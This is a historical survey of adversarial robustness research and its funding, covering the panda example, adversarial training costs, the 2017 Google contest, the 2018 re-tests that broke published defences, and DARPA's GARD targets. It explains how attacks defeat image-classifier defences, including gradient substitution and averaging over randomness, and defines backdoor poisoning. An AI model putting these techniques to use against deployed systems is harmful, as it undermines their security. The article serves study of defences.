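# Funding and attention in adversarial robustness research, 2013 to 2026

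## What adversarial robustness research is and who pays for it

Adversarial robustness research studies how machine-learning systems behave when someone chooses their inputs or training data to make them fail. Papers on fooling spam filters and similar programs go back to at least 2004. The subject grew into a field of its own after 2013, when researchers found that the neural networks behind recent advances in computer vision had the same weakness. Until about 2022, most of the work concerned image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of categories. Much of it now concerns language models. Technology companies, government agencies and charitable foundations have funded the research on very different terms.

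An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. The best-known one comes from Google. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled correctly and shifted its colour values up or down by .007, which on GoogLeNet's scale is the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record. A person sees no difference, but GoogLeNet's answer changed from "panda" to "gibbon" (labels as given in a later survey, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

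Such a small change works because all its parts push the output in the same direction. Goodfellow and colleagues explained this with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every value that has a negative weight by ε, the output rises by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of the weights. GoogLeNet takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 values. In a linear model with that many inputs, shifts of .007 would move the output by about 1,050 times the average weight size. Random noise of the same strength changes the output very little because its effects mostly cancel.

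Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same method to work on them. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, computes how the model's error would change with each input value and moves every value one step in the direction that increases the error. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, one network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images. Training on digits with random noise added made little difference, with an error rate of 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. Training on attacked digits cut the error rate to 17.9%.

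### Threat models, bounds and scores

A figure like 17.9% means little without a statement of what the attacker may do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call this statement a threat model in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences. They divide it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be to cause any mistake or one particular mistake. A malware writer, for instance, wants a detector to pass a malicious program as harmless and has no use for the opposite error.

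For images, researchers usually describe the attacker's capabilities with a perturbation bound, written ε, which limits how much any colour value may change. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the usual bound is 8/255, or eight steps on a scale from 0 to 255. A tight bound makes it safe to assume that the attack doesn't change the correct answer, and it lets researchers define robustness exactly. It is also artificial, since a malware writer, for example, can change as much of a program as he likes, provided that it still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues concede that this threat model is "highly limited" but defend it as a useful exercise, arguing that a model which fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones.

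In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and so can compute exactly which changes to an input do the most damage. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, adds a range of gray-box cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a model's design but not its parameters. Carlini and colleagues want every defence tested against an adaptive attack, which is designed against that particular defence with full knowledge of how it works. Otherwise, a defence can look strong merely because it disrupts the standard attacks. They say other researchers quickly broke most defences proposed in papers.

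An attacker can also tamper with a model earlier, by adding or altering some of its training data. This is called a poisoning attack. A backdoor is a poisoning attack that plants a hidden trigger. For example, the attacker adds a small sticker to some training images, and the trained model behaves normally until an input contains the same sticker.

The field's main score is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, and it classified 95.01% of clean pictures correctly but none of the attacked ones. The best-known early defended network, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) built for *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, scored 87.3% on clean pictures and 45.8% under a 20-step attack that could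 change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The same network scored 50.0% against a seven-step attack and 56.1% against a single-step attack. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit that a better attack may lower, and a researcher who tests with a weak attack will overstate a model's robustness.

### Adversarial training and its cost

Mądry and colleagues got their result by adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs generated afresh as it learns. For a training set of M examples, their formula for the aim comes to this:

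$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ L(\theta;\ x_i+\delta_i;\ y_i)$$

Here xᵢ is one training input, yᵢ is its correct label, θ stands for the model's parameters, and δᵢ is the attacker's change to that input, which can alter each colour value by at most the perturbation bound ε. The loss L measures how wrong the model is. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the permitted change that makes the model most wrong. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the parameters to make the average loss on those worst cases as small as possible.

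Nobody can solve the inner step exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, which starts at a random point within the bound, takes a small step in the harmful direction, moves any value outside the bound back within it, and repeats. They used seven steps in training.

The repeated attack steps make the method require much more computation. Each step needs a forward pass through the whole network to get its output and a backward pass to work out which way to change the input, about as much work as an ordinary training update. Shafahi and colleagues point out that taking K attack steps before each update therefore multiplies the computation by roughly K+1. They report 780 minutes for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 minutes with a seven-step attack, about seven times as long. More recent timings in *TAET* (2025) rise from 54 seconds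 with five attack steps to 270 seconds with 40.

A university group willing to wait could do adversarial training on small images. It took far more computing power on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs at much higher resolution. By early 2019 two teams had managed it, one with 128 high-end graphics processors and the other with 53. Shafahi and colleagues described clusters of that kind as far beyond most organisations. Whoever owned such hardware therefore had some say over which experiments were done.

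Faster methods soon followed. Shafahi and colleagues used the backward pass of each training update to improve the attack as well, and trained an ImageNet model on four processors in two days. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) went back to a single gradient-sign step, started it from a random point, and trained a CIFAR-10 model to 45% robust accuracy in six minutes, compared with 80 hours for Mądry's method. Much of that gap came from their use of a different network and general tricks for fast training. When they applied the same tricks to Mądry's seven-step method, it took only 69 minutes and reached 50.7%.

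The one-step shortcut can also fail in a way that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. The model learns to resist the attack it trains on, but its accuracy against a multi-step attack drops to nearly zero, sometimes within a single pass through the data. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a one-step method that varies the step size to avoid this collapse, but still recommends multi-step training when computing cost is not a major concern. The group, at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, lacked the computing power to try one newer type of network on ImageNet. The same arithmetic applies to language models. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) puts each attack step at about 4ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word pieces, that the model processes.

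### How the money arrives

Carlini and colleagues list three reasons for studying defences, and each suits a different kind of funder. The most obvious is that real attackers exist, which is reason enough for a defence ministry or a company with a product to protect. The second is to find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, but an adversary searching for it may find it quickly. This matters to people who worry about accidents with advanced AI, even when there is no attacker. The third reason is scientific, since adversarial examples reveal a gap between machine and human perception that ordinary test scores don't show.

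A funder's motive shapes research only as far as the terms of payment allow. Agency contracts with milestones give the funder the most control. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, works through programme managers who stay for about three to five years. *To cast a javelin into the infinite spaces of the future*, an archived profile of the agency, describes how they define their own programmes, set milestones and track the progress of the contracted teams, which DARPA calls performers. Their main tool is the broad agency announcement, a public document that sets out what research the agency will pay for and how it will judge the results. The agency can choose the problem, the timetable and the test, while researchers choose their methods and whether to apply. It can also rule out whole lines of work, as it did with the invention of new attacks in *Guaranteeing AI Robustness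 against Deception (GARD)* (2019).

Peer-reviewed public grants start with a researcher's own idea. At the US National Science Foundation (NSF), staff typically send a proposal to at least three outside experts, who judge its intellectual merit and its likely benefit to society, which NSF calls "broader impacts". The reviewers only advise, and a programme officer then recommends for or against an award, according to NSF's *Merit Review Process*. The agency shapes research through the calls it issues, the size of each budget and the officer's sense of which projects belong together, but it has very little control over what a professor does in the third year of a grant. Staff have been gaining influence relative to reviewers. NSF's *Merit Review For a Changing Landscape* (2025) endorses expert review as the best way to award money but favours giving programme directors as much power as possible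 over the portfolio. Late in 2025, NSF also relaxed its practice of seeking three or more reviews, partly to distribute money faster.

A private foundation can choose a researcher to fund without holding a competition. Its staff read a professor's work, ask around, and offer several years of support, often with only a loose description of the topic. The foundation influences the research almost entirely by choosing whom to fund and whether to renew the grant. Between those decisions, the professor can change direction as the work develops, and can even leave the field. The grant also pays for doctoral students, so its effects may appear years later in other people's work.

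In a company laboratory, the employer funds the research. Managers decide whom to hire, how much computing each project gets and whether results can be published, and they can move a whole group to another subject without waiting for a grant to run out. They may still give researchers a lot of freedom. Three Google researchers wrote the panda paper, which described the attack in full and included a formula that anyone could implement in one line of code.

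Prizes and contests pay only the winners, and only after the work is done. The organiser sets the task and the scoring rule but doesn't control who enters or how they work. The scoring rule still strongly influences what entrants work on, because they focus on whatever it counts and ignore the rest. Contests can also affect subjects the organiser never had in mind. Wong and colleagues, for example, borrowed techniques from entries to DAWNBench, a competition to train ordinary networks quickly and cheaply.

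Researchers seldom rely on only one of these sources. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge NSF grants, two kinds of Google fellowship and a Sloan Foundation fellowship, and they thank a colleague for the use of his computers. Attributing a paper like theirs to a single funder involves some guesswork.

### Signs of attention

Attention is harder to trace than money, and each of the usual signs has a flaw. One sign is the number of papers on the subject, for which Carlini (2018) points readers to an unfiltered list. That number rises almost automatically when machine learning as a whole is growing. The share of machine-learning papers that deal with robustness corrects for that growth, but it can fall while robustness research is still expanding. Another sign is progress on benchmarks such as *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard that tests defences with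 a common set of attacks. Progress may slow because people have left or because the problem is hard. Leading researchers' choices of where to work can signal a change before the counts do, but this evidence comes from only a handful of careers.

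## 2013 to 2018: company laboratories and contests build the field

Adversarial examples entered deep learning through *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). The first half of the paper covers what individual units inside an image-recognition network respond to. The second half reports that altering a picture so slightly that a person would hardly notice could change the network's answer. Three of the seven authors worked at Google, a fourth listed both New York University and Facebook, and the others were at New York University and the University of Montreal. The researchers, who had no security purpose, were puzzled that networks that did so well on new photographs could fail on a near-copy of one they had just classified correctly.

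To find the change, they took a picture x with m pixel values, picked a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest alteration r that would make the network f answer l:

$$\min_{r}\ \|r\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

The second condition keeps every pixel within the range of a real image. Finding an exact solution is infeasible for a deep network, so the researchers approximated one with L-BFGS, a standard numerical optimiser. This method worked on every picture they tried, including those tested on a network with about a billion parameters trained on 10 million YouTube images.

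The altered pictures also fooled networks other than the one they were made for. When Szegedy and colleagues altered handwritten digits to fool one small network, an even smaller one got 20.3% of them wrong, though it made no errors on digits altered with stronger random noise. Across all their pairs of models, the share of altered pictures that also fooled the second model ranged from 2% to 87%. This made the finding relevant to security, because an attacker who couldn't see inside a model might still fool it by practising on a model of his own.

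L-BFGS was slow because it ran a whole optimisation for each picture. By late 2014 Goodfellow had moved from Montreal to Google, where he and two colleagues published the one-step attack behind the panda picture. The new attack produced altered images quickly enough to use during training. The three researchers were as interested in ordinary accuracy as in defence. Training on altered digits cut one network's error rate on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network averaged 0.78%.

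### A cheap subject to work on

Anyone with a modest computer could now contribute to the field. MNIST and CIFAR-10 are free, and their images are small. Each of MNIST's 60,000 training images has only 784 pixels. Researchers could support a new defence with results on these datasets, without the hardware that ImageNet required.

Free software also did much to build the field. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) explains how to run the one-step attack with a single function call. Alexey Kurakin of Google Brain helped to maintain CleverHans. Jonas Rauber, a doctoral student in Matthias Bethge's group at the University of Tübingen, helped to develop a second attack library, Foolbox. IBM released its Adversarial Robustness Toolbox in 2018 and later developed it with DARPA's support. The same people often built the tools and ran the contests. The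 *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018), a proposal for a contest at that year's NIPS conference, lists Kurakin, Rauber and Bethge among its organisers.

Robust accuracy gave researchers a single number to improve. They could propose a defence, run a standard attack and report the score without access to a real system or evidence about real attackers. By July 2018, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues had counted well over fifty recent papers that followed essentially the same rules, in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They thought these clear, measurable rules made follow-up research easy but were the wrong ones for security.

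### Google's 2017 contest

Under this arrangement, researchers tested their own defences and might attack them badly. Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, tried to fix this with a competition between independent teams at the 2017 meeting of NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) explains that the organisers expected machine learning to become much more powerful, and feared that attackers could use similar flaws to take control of it. They therefore counted robustness as part of AI safety. Foundations later made the same argument when they funded such research.

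The contest ran from July to 1 October 2017 on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. It had one track for defences and two for attacks. In one attack track any wrong answer counted, and in the other the attack had to produce a chosen wrong answer. Teams submitted programs, which Google ran on 100 of its cloud machines. Each attack altered 5,000 photographs that the teams had never seen, in batches of 100. For each batch, the organisers randomly chose a limit of 4, 8, 12 or 16 steps out of 255 on the change to each colour value. A program had 500 seconds to process each batch. Attackers couldn't inspect or query the defences they would face.

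A defence d earned a point whenever it labelled an attacked picture correctly, and its score was the average over all attacks:

$$\text{score}(d)=\frac{1}{|A|\,N}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[\,d(a(I_k))=y_k\,\big]$$

A is the set of attacks, N is the number of pictures, Iₖ is one picture and yₖ is its correct label. The term in square brackets equals 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong.

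The final round drew 107 defences, 91 attacks of the first kind and 65 of the second. A team from Tsinghua University in Beijing won all three tracks. Its defence got 95.3% of the pictures right on average, but only 11.8% against the attack that worked best against it. The best worst-case score, 53.6%, belonged to the entry in 24th place. The contest ranked defences by their average scores, and the organisers calculated the worst-case scores only afterwards. The worst-case score would have been the right measure of security, because a real attacker would use whatever worked best.

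The Tsinghua team trained a network to estimate the attacker's noise and subtract it before the picture reached the classifier. They trained it to make the classifier's internal response to the cleaned picture match its response to the original. The contest entry used 14 kinds of attack in training and averaged the outputs of four classifiers, according to the team's paper, *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017).

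The defence failed once an attacker knew about it. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, took the Tsinghua team's published code, treated the noise remover and the classifier as a single network, and ran the standard multi-step attack on it without modification. Accuracy fell to 0% with changes of at most 4/255, the smallest bound in the contest. The team had claimed white-box protection only against attackers who didn't know about the noise remover. Athalye and Carlini replied that any serious attacker would consider that there might be a defence and try to get around it.

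### How the 2018 defences failed

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls 2018 "a loud year" for attacks and defences, and describes that spring's ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, as full of new defences. Most of them were broken before the conference opened. In February, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-examined nine accepted papers that claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model. One of the nine proposed a way to detect attacked images rather than a defence as such. They excluded two defences with mathematical guarantees and one that claimed only black-box security. They tested each method on the data and within the perturbation bound that its inventors had chosen. Six failed completely and a seventh failed in part.

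All seven spoiled the gradient, the direction of change that increases the model's error. Standard attacks follow the gradient, so spoiling it can stop them while leaving the model's mistakes in place. Athalye and colleagues called this effect "obfuscated gradients" and found three causes.

Some defences contained a step that has no useful gradient. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in the colour usually leaves the row as it was, and the gradient is then zero. Athalye and colleagues ran such a defence normally to get the model's answer, but substituted a smooth approximation when they worked backwards to compute the gradient. The simplest case is a cleaning step g that hardly alters the picture. Since g(x) is close to x, the attacker can ignore g on the way back:

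$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}}\ \approx\ \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The result is slightly wrong at every step, but over many steps it still leads to an adversarial example.

Other defences made random changes to the picture or the network, so a gradient computed from one random draw was misleading for the next. Attackers solved this by averaging the gradient over several draws, and ten were enough against one of the defences. The third group passed the picture through a long internal loop, which made the gradient vanish almost completely or grow out of control. Against these defences, the attacker could search over a different variable or use the same substitution trick.

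The table compares the accuracy under attack reported in some of the original papers with the accuracy Athalye and colleagues measured. The defences in the last two rows held up. Datasets and perturbation bounds differ between rows, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Defence | Images | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
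| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations, such as rebuilding a picture from clean patches | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves a picture towards more typical ones | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 45.8% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training, a variant | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |

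Some of the original tests had been very weak. One randomised defence had been tested only against a single-step attack. The inventors of random resizing had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues carried it out. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training lowered its score from 47% to 30%. Experienced researchers made these mistakes too, including Goodfellow, who helped invent thermometer encoding.

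All nine papers had passed peer review at a leading conference, so accepted papers were a very misleading guide to the field's progress that winter. Athalye was at MIT, and Carlini and Wagner were at Berkeley. The US National Science Foundation, the chipmaker Qualcomm and the Hewlett Foundation funded their work. Universities and public grants thus supported some of the most useful research of this supposedly company-led period. Companies were hiring, though, and by September Carlini was at Google Brain.

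### The stop sign and the case against small changes

Most of these experiments altered image files. Kurakin had already shown that adversarial examples could work in the physical world, and in 2017 Ivan Evtimov, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues altered stop signs to fool an image classifier. The stop sign was a much better example than the panda for explaining the problem to journalists and defence officials, because everyone knows what the sign is for and can picture the crash. Researchers also used altered street signs to justify their work, perhaps more often than any other scenario, according to Gilmer and colleagues.

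"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (2018) argued that attacks on stop signs were a poor justification for studying small changes to images. Four of its five authors, including Goodfellow, worked at Google Brain, the group that had done most to popularise the subject. The paper pointed out that a vandal who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing ones anyway. The altered signs in the 2017 experiment weren't subtle, so they didn't fit the small-change rules they were supposed to motivate.

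Other favourite examples were little more convincing. A driver who wants to avoid speeding tickets gains little from a number plate that only a computer misreads, because a person may check the photograph. A spray that makes the plate unreadable to humans as well would work better. Spammers are real attackers, but they write their messages from scratch and don't care whether these resemble an earlier version. People who stream pay-per-view boxing illegally can crop the video or film a television screen, and their viewers tolerate the result. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product that someone would want to attack and where the attacker would have to make the change undetectable, but found none.

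Their second objection concerned ordinary mistakes. Under the standard rules, an attacker receives a random picture and may alter it slightly, but he can also leave it alone and hope that the model misclassifies it. Many defences raised the error rate on unaltered pictures, which made this second approach more likely to succeed.

Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on this point and gave his own view in the same paper. He argued that a model's error rate on ordinary pictures matters much less for security than whether an attacker can easily find errors and repeat them. He thought that how much accuracy on ordinary pictures to give up should depend on how often attackers are likely to appear. In one comparison from his earlier work, a defended model was worth using only if attackers supplied at least 7.1% of the inputs.

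The main reply to the first objection was that nobody had meant the small-change problem to describe real attacks. According to Gilmer and colleagues, it was intended in the panda paper as a toy problem. Small changes don't affect a picture's correct label, so a computer can score millions of attacked pictures without a person checking them. The hope was that a solution would also help with harder problems. Carlini and colleagues later defended the small-change problem similarly, as a minimum that any secure model should meet.

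Gilmer and colleagues tested that hope. They took the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken under the standard rules, and altered only the background of each picture, by any amount. A person could still read every digit, but the model got all of them wrong. In a second attack they drew a line across the digit at a random angle, and half the time this caused an error within about six tries. The reply therefore justifies the small-change problem as basic research and as a way to expose weak models, but it doesn't support the claim, common in papers of the time, that progress on the problem makes real systems safer. Gilmer and colleagues advised researchers to study a realistic attacker or stop presenting the work as security.

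### A contest with no limit on the attacker

Two months later, Google proposed a contest that dropped the small-change rule. Brown and Olsson (2018) announced it on 13 September in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*. Five of the six organisers were at Google, and the sixth, Paul Christiano, was at OpenAI. The task was to tell birds from bicycles. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) chose this task in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* because people find it easy and ordinary networks can do it perfectly when nobody is attacking them.

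Attackers could submit any picture, provided every human judge agreed it plainly showed a bird or a bicycle. They would have the defence's code and trained model. A defence could decline to answer when it was unsure, but it had to answer correctly on at least 80% of a private set of normal pictures. A single confident mistake would eliminate it. Half the prize pool would go to the first defence to survive for 90 days, and the other half to attackers. The organisers promised a large pool but hadn't yet fixed the amount.

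These rules avoided the main faults of the 2017 contest, because a defence couldn't benefit from the attacker's ignorance and good average results couldn't make up for one failure. But they also ruled out the automatic scoring that had helped the field grow. People had to look at every attack, so the organisers planned to limit each team to ten a day.

The contest began with a warm-up against three fixed attacks, to check that the task was possible. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, the contest's online code repository, records each model's accuracy on the 80% of pictures it was most confident about. Google's baseline, a network trained on ImageNet, got 1.6% right under one attack and 4% under another. In January 2019 a team from Carnegie Mellon and Lehigh universities reached at least 95% under all three attacks. That December, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model that scored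 100% on all three.

Brown and colleagues had warned that entrants might win the warm-up by tailoring their models to the three known attacks. Only the full contest, which apparently never opened, could have shown whether these two had done so. The repository's front page still describes the organisers as checking the December 2019 entry and "preparing to launch" the next phase. Good First Issue's directory listing, *unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, dates the last change to the code to September 2020 and names the repository's owner as Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded academic robustness research as AI safety work.

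## What DARPA asked for in 2019

DARPA published the broad agency announcement for GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) on 12 February 2019, while Google's bird-or-bicycle contest was still in its warm-up phase. The agency offered to fund four years of work on theory, defences and a shared way of testing them. Universities, companies and non-profit bodies, including foreign ones, had until 11 April to submit proposals. DARPA stated no total budget, and the size of each award would depend on the quality of the proposals and the money available.

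### An arms race and a pessimistic field

DARPA justified the programme by pointing to the failure of earlier defences. Researchers kept inventing attacks that needed less knowledge of the target and did more damage, and each new defence prompted an attack that got past it, which the agency called an arms race. It wrote that the field "now appears increasingly pessimistic" because good defences might prove much harder to design than new attacks. It added that recent theory suggested attacks on deep networks were inevitable. Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* quotes the sentence about pessimism from an earlier description of the programme, so DARPA had made that argument before it published the full announcement.

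The pessimism was fairly new. In 2017, months before Athalye and colleagues broke most of the defences they re-tested, Mądry and colleagues had written that secure neural networks were "within reach". The period in between was only partly an "arms race", because defences failed as much from weak testing as from strong attacks. DARPA complained that tests of robustness often relied on simplistic measures with little relevance to security, and DARPA's *GARD*, a later summary of the programme, repeats the criticism.

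The agency singled out adversarial training as promising because it works against any attack that stays within the perturbation bound. But the method was slow, and it protected a model only against the kind of change used in training. A network trained to resist small shifts in every pixel may still fail when an attacker changes a few pixels a lot.

DARPA's public statement, *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), was simpler than the announcement that followed six days later. In it, programme manager Hava Siegelmann said that "we've rushed ahead, paying little attention to vulnerabilities" in machine learning. The statement's example was the altered stop sign, which a model had read as a 45 mph speed limit. Gilmer and his colleagues had criticised that example seven months earlier. However, DARPA also planned to test defences on physical objects, which was part of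 what these critics wanted.

GARD had three objectives: a theory of what makes a learning system defensible, defences that work against broad classes of attack, and realistic scenarios for testing which defence works best in a given situation with given resources. DARPA would not fund defences against single attacks or research that mainly made small improvements to current practice. Siegelmann suggested the immune system as a model, because it remembers an attack and responds better to the next one. Applicants could borrow such ideas, but they would get no credit for biological accuracy in itself.

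### Teams and timetable

DARPA split the work into two technical areas. It expected to fund several teams in the first, on theory and defences, and one team in the second, on testing.

Theorists could look for the causes of vulnerability, devise new measures of robustness, or calculate what a defence should cost in a given situation. DARPA would judge them mostly by their papers and set them no numerical target. The defence builders, whose work DARPA called the heart of the programme, would face regular scored tests. The testing team would build the software testbed, collect published attacks and program the standard defences used for comparison. It would also have to make the testbed usable by other organisations, and DARPA expected the team to release the code as open source.

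No organisation could win awards in both areas, so none would build the test for its own defence. A separate government evaluator would devise the scenarios and run the evaluations. This arrangement addressed a problem seen in 2018, when researchers had tested their own defences too weakly.

The plan assumed a start on 1 December 2019 and ran for 48 months. Phase 1 lasted 12 months and covered one sensor at a time, such as a single camera. Phase 2 lasted 18 months and added multiple cameras or sound sources, backdoors, combinations of attacks and black-box attackers. Phase 3, also 18 months long, mixed different kinds of sensor and allowed defences that adapt or collect extra data. DARPA left white-box attackers until this last phase, although academic researchers had been testing against them since at least 2017 and they were already the normal test for a serious image defence. At least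 one scenario in each phase had to take place in the physical world.

Teams had to meet for review twice a year, report on technical progress every quarter and on spending every month, hold a monthly call with the programme manager, and submit their source code. DARPA reserved the right to fund projects in stages, with options for continued work at the end of a phase. That gave it several chances to stop paying, though it didn't say that a missed target would end a contract.

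### The two scores

Robust accuracy is hard to compare between tasks, because some tasks are harder than others even when nobody attacks. DARPA therefore scored defences against two reference points: an undefended model that nobody is attacking, and a model under attack with a standard defence. The scores use four accuracies:

- N is the accuracy of the undefended model without an attack.
- P is its accuracy under attack.
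- B is the accuracy under attack with a standard defence.
- M is the accuracy under attack with the new defence.

The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence recovers. The Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) divides the same recovery by what the standard defence recovers:

$$\text{DFOM}=\frac{M-P}{N-P}\qquad\qquad\text{DIBD}=\frac{M-P}{B-P}$$

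Suppose an undefended model is 90% accurate normally (N = 0.90) and 10% accurate under attack (P = 0.10). A standard defence raises accuracy under attack to 40% (B = 0.40), and a new one raises it to 60% (M = 0.60). The attack lowers the undefended model's accuracy by 0.80. The new defence recovers 0.50 of that, so its DFOM is 0.50/0.80, or 0.625. The standard defence recovers 0.30, so the new defence has a DIBD of 0.50/0.30, or 1.67.

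DARPA wanted teams to exceed these values:

| Score | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFOM, for images, sound and video | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| DIBD, for images | 1.3 | 2 | 3 |
| DIBD, for sound and video | 1.3 | 10 | 100 |

The defence in the example meets both Phase 1 targets for images and misses both Phase 2 targets. The DIBD is the stricter test here. A new defence would need only 34% accuracy under attack for a DFOM of 0.3, which is less than the standard defence already achieves, but it would need 49% for a DIBD of 1.3. For Phase 2, it would need 66% to meet the DFOM target and 70% to meet the DIBD target.

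DARPA also listed simpler differences between the four accuracies. It described one of these, N − M, as the accuracy restored by a defence, but it is the accuracy still missing. DARPA warned that a team could game this number by pairing a weak defence with a weak attack. The choice of attack also affects the two main scores, since P, B and M all depend on it.

DARPA's rule for random variation is unclear. A defence's score depends on which inputs are drawn for the test, and DARPA required the targets to "be in the 90th percentile" of the values from random samples. Taken literally, this would let a defence pass by beating the target on only the best tenth of the samples. DARPA more likely meant that a defence should beat the target on nine samples out of ten.

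### Targets that a perfect defence could miss

The two scores are closely related. If R is the share of the lost accuracy that the standard defence recovers, then

$$\text{DIBD}=\frac{\text{DFOM}}{R},\qquad R=\frac{B-P}{N-P}$$

A defence that restores all the lost accuracy has a DFOM of 1, so its DIBD is 1/R. In the example, R is 0.375, so such a defence scores 2.67, which is below the Phase 3 image target of 3. A score of 3 would require 100% accuracy on attacked inputs, compared with the undefended model's 90% on unattacked inputs, and a score of 100 would require 3,010%.

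A DIBD of 3 is possible only where the standard defence recovers less than a third of the accuracy lost to the attack, assuming a defended model under attack can't beat the undefended model's normal accuracy. For a DIBD of 10, the standard defence must recover less than a tenth, and for a DIBD of 100, less than 1%. Whether a team could meet its target therefore depended heavily on how badly the standard defence worked, which the team didn't control.

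For images, DARPA cited Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training as an example of a standard defence. On CIFAR-10, their ordinary network classified 95.2% of clean images correctly, and their defended network classified 45.8% correctly under the strongest attack they tested. If that attack reduces an undefended model's accuracy to almost zero, a perfect defence would have a DIBD of about 2.1, so it could pass Phase 2 but not Phase 3.

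Weaker attacks make the target harder to reach, because the standard defence already works well against them. When Mądry and colleagues tested their defended network on pictures altered to fool an ordinary one, it still got 86.0% right. If an undefended model gets almost all of these pictures wrong, even a perfect defence has a DIBD of only 1.1, short of the Phase 1 target. DARPA called these attacks blind, because the attacker can't query the model or look inside it. They would have suited the first year, before the planned introduction of black-box attacks.

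The final DFOM target had a separate problem because defences usually lower accuracy on clean inputs. Mądry's defended network got 87.3% of clean pictures right. Unless attacks improve its accuracy, its DFOM can't exceed 0.92, which is below the Phase 3 target of 0.95. This loss of accuracy persists. In the comparison of CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* (2026), no defended model beat an undefended one of the same design on clean pictures, and the directly matched pairs differed by 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points.

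Recent results on standard image tests give an idea of how ambitious the targets were. The best ImageNet model in *VanillaBench* had a robust accuracy of 64%, and the undefended reference model classified 93.58% of clean images correctly. That puts the DFOM at 0.68 or less, just under the Phase 2 target. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists a leading CIFAR-10 defence from 2023 at 70.69% and the fast one-step method of Wong, Rice and Kolter at 43.21%. If the one-step method is the standard defence and the undefended model gets nothing right, the DIBD is 1.6, which also misses the Phase 2 target. GARD's scenarios differed from these benchmarks, so the figures don't show whether its teams met their targets.

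### Why 100 for sound and video?

DARPA gave no reason for setting the sound and video targets so much higher. It may have expected the standard defence to be nearly useless there. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019), a paper on attacking speech systems, says that adversarial training had "not seen much success" in protecting speech and voice models. If a standard defence recovers almost nothing, a moderately good new one can easily reach a DIBD of 100.

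*Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on State-of-the-art Speaker Recognition Systems* (2021) used a task from one of GARD's evaluations, in which a model had to recognise which of 40 people was speaking. The model was right every time when it was not under attack. A multi-step attack that could change the sound wave by at most 0.01, on a scale from −1 to 1, cut its accuracy to zero. The researchers then retrained the model to cope with random noise and added such noise to each recording before classifying it. Accuracy under attack rose to 97.7%, for a DFOM of 0.98, which was better than the final target.

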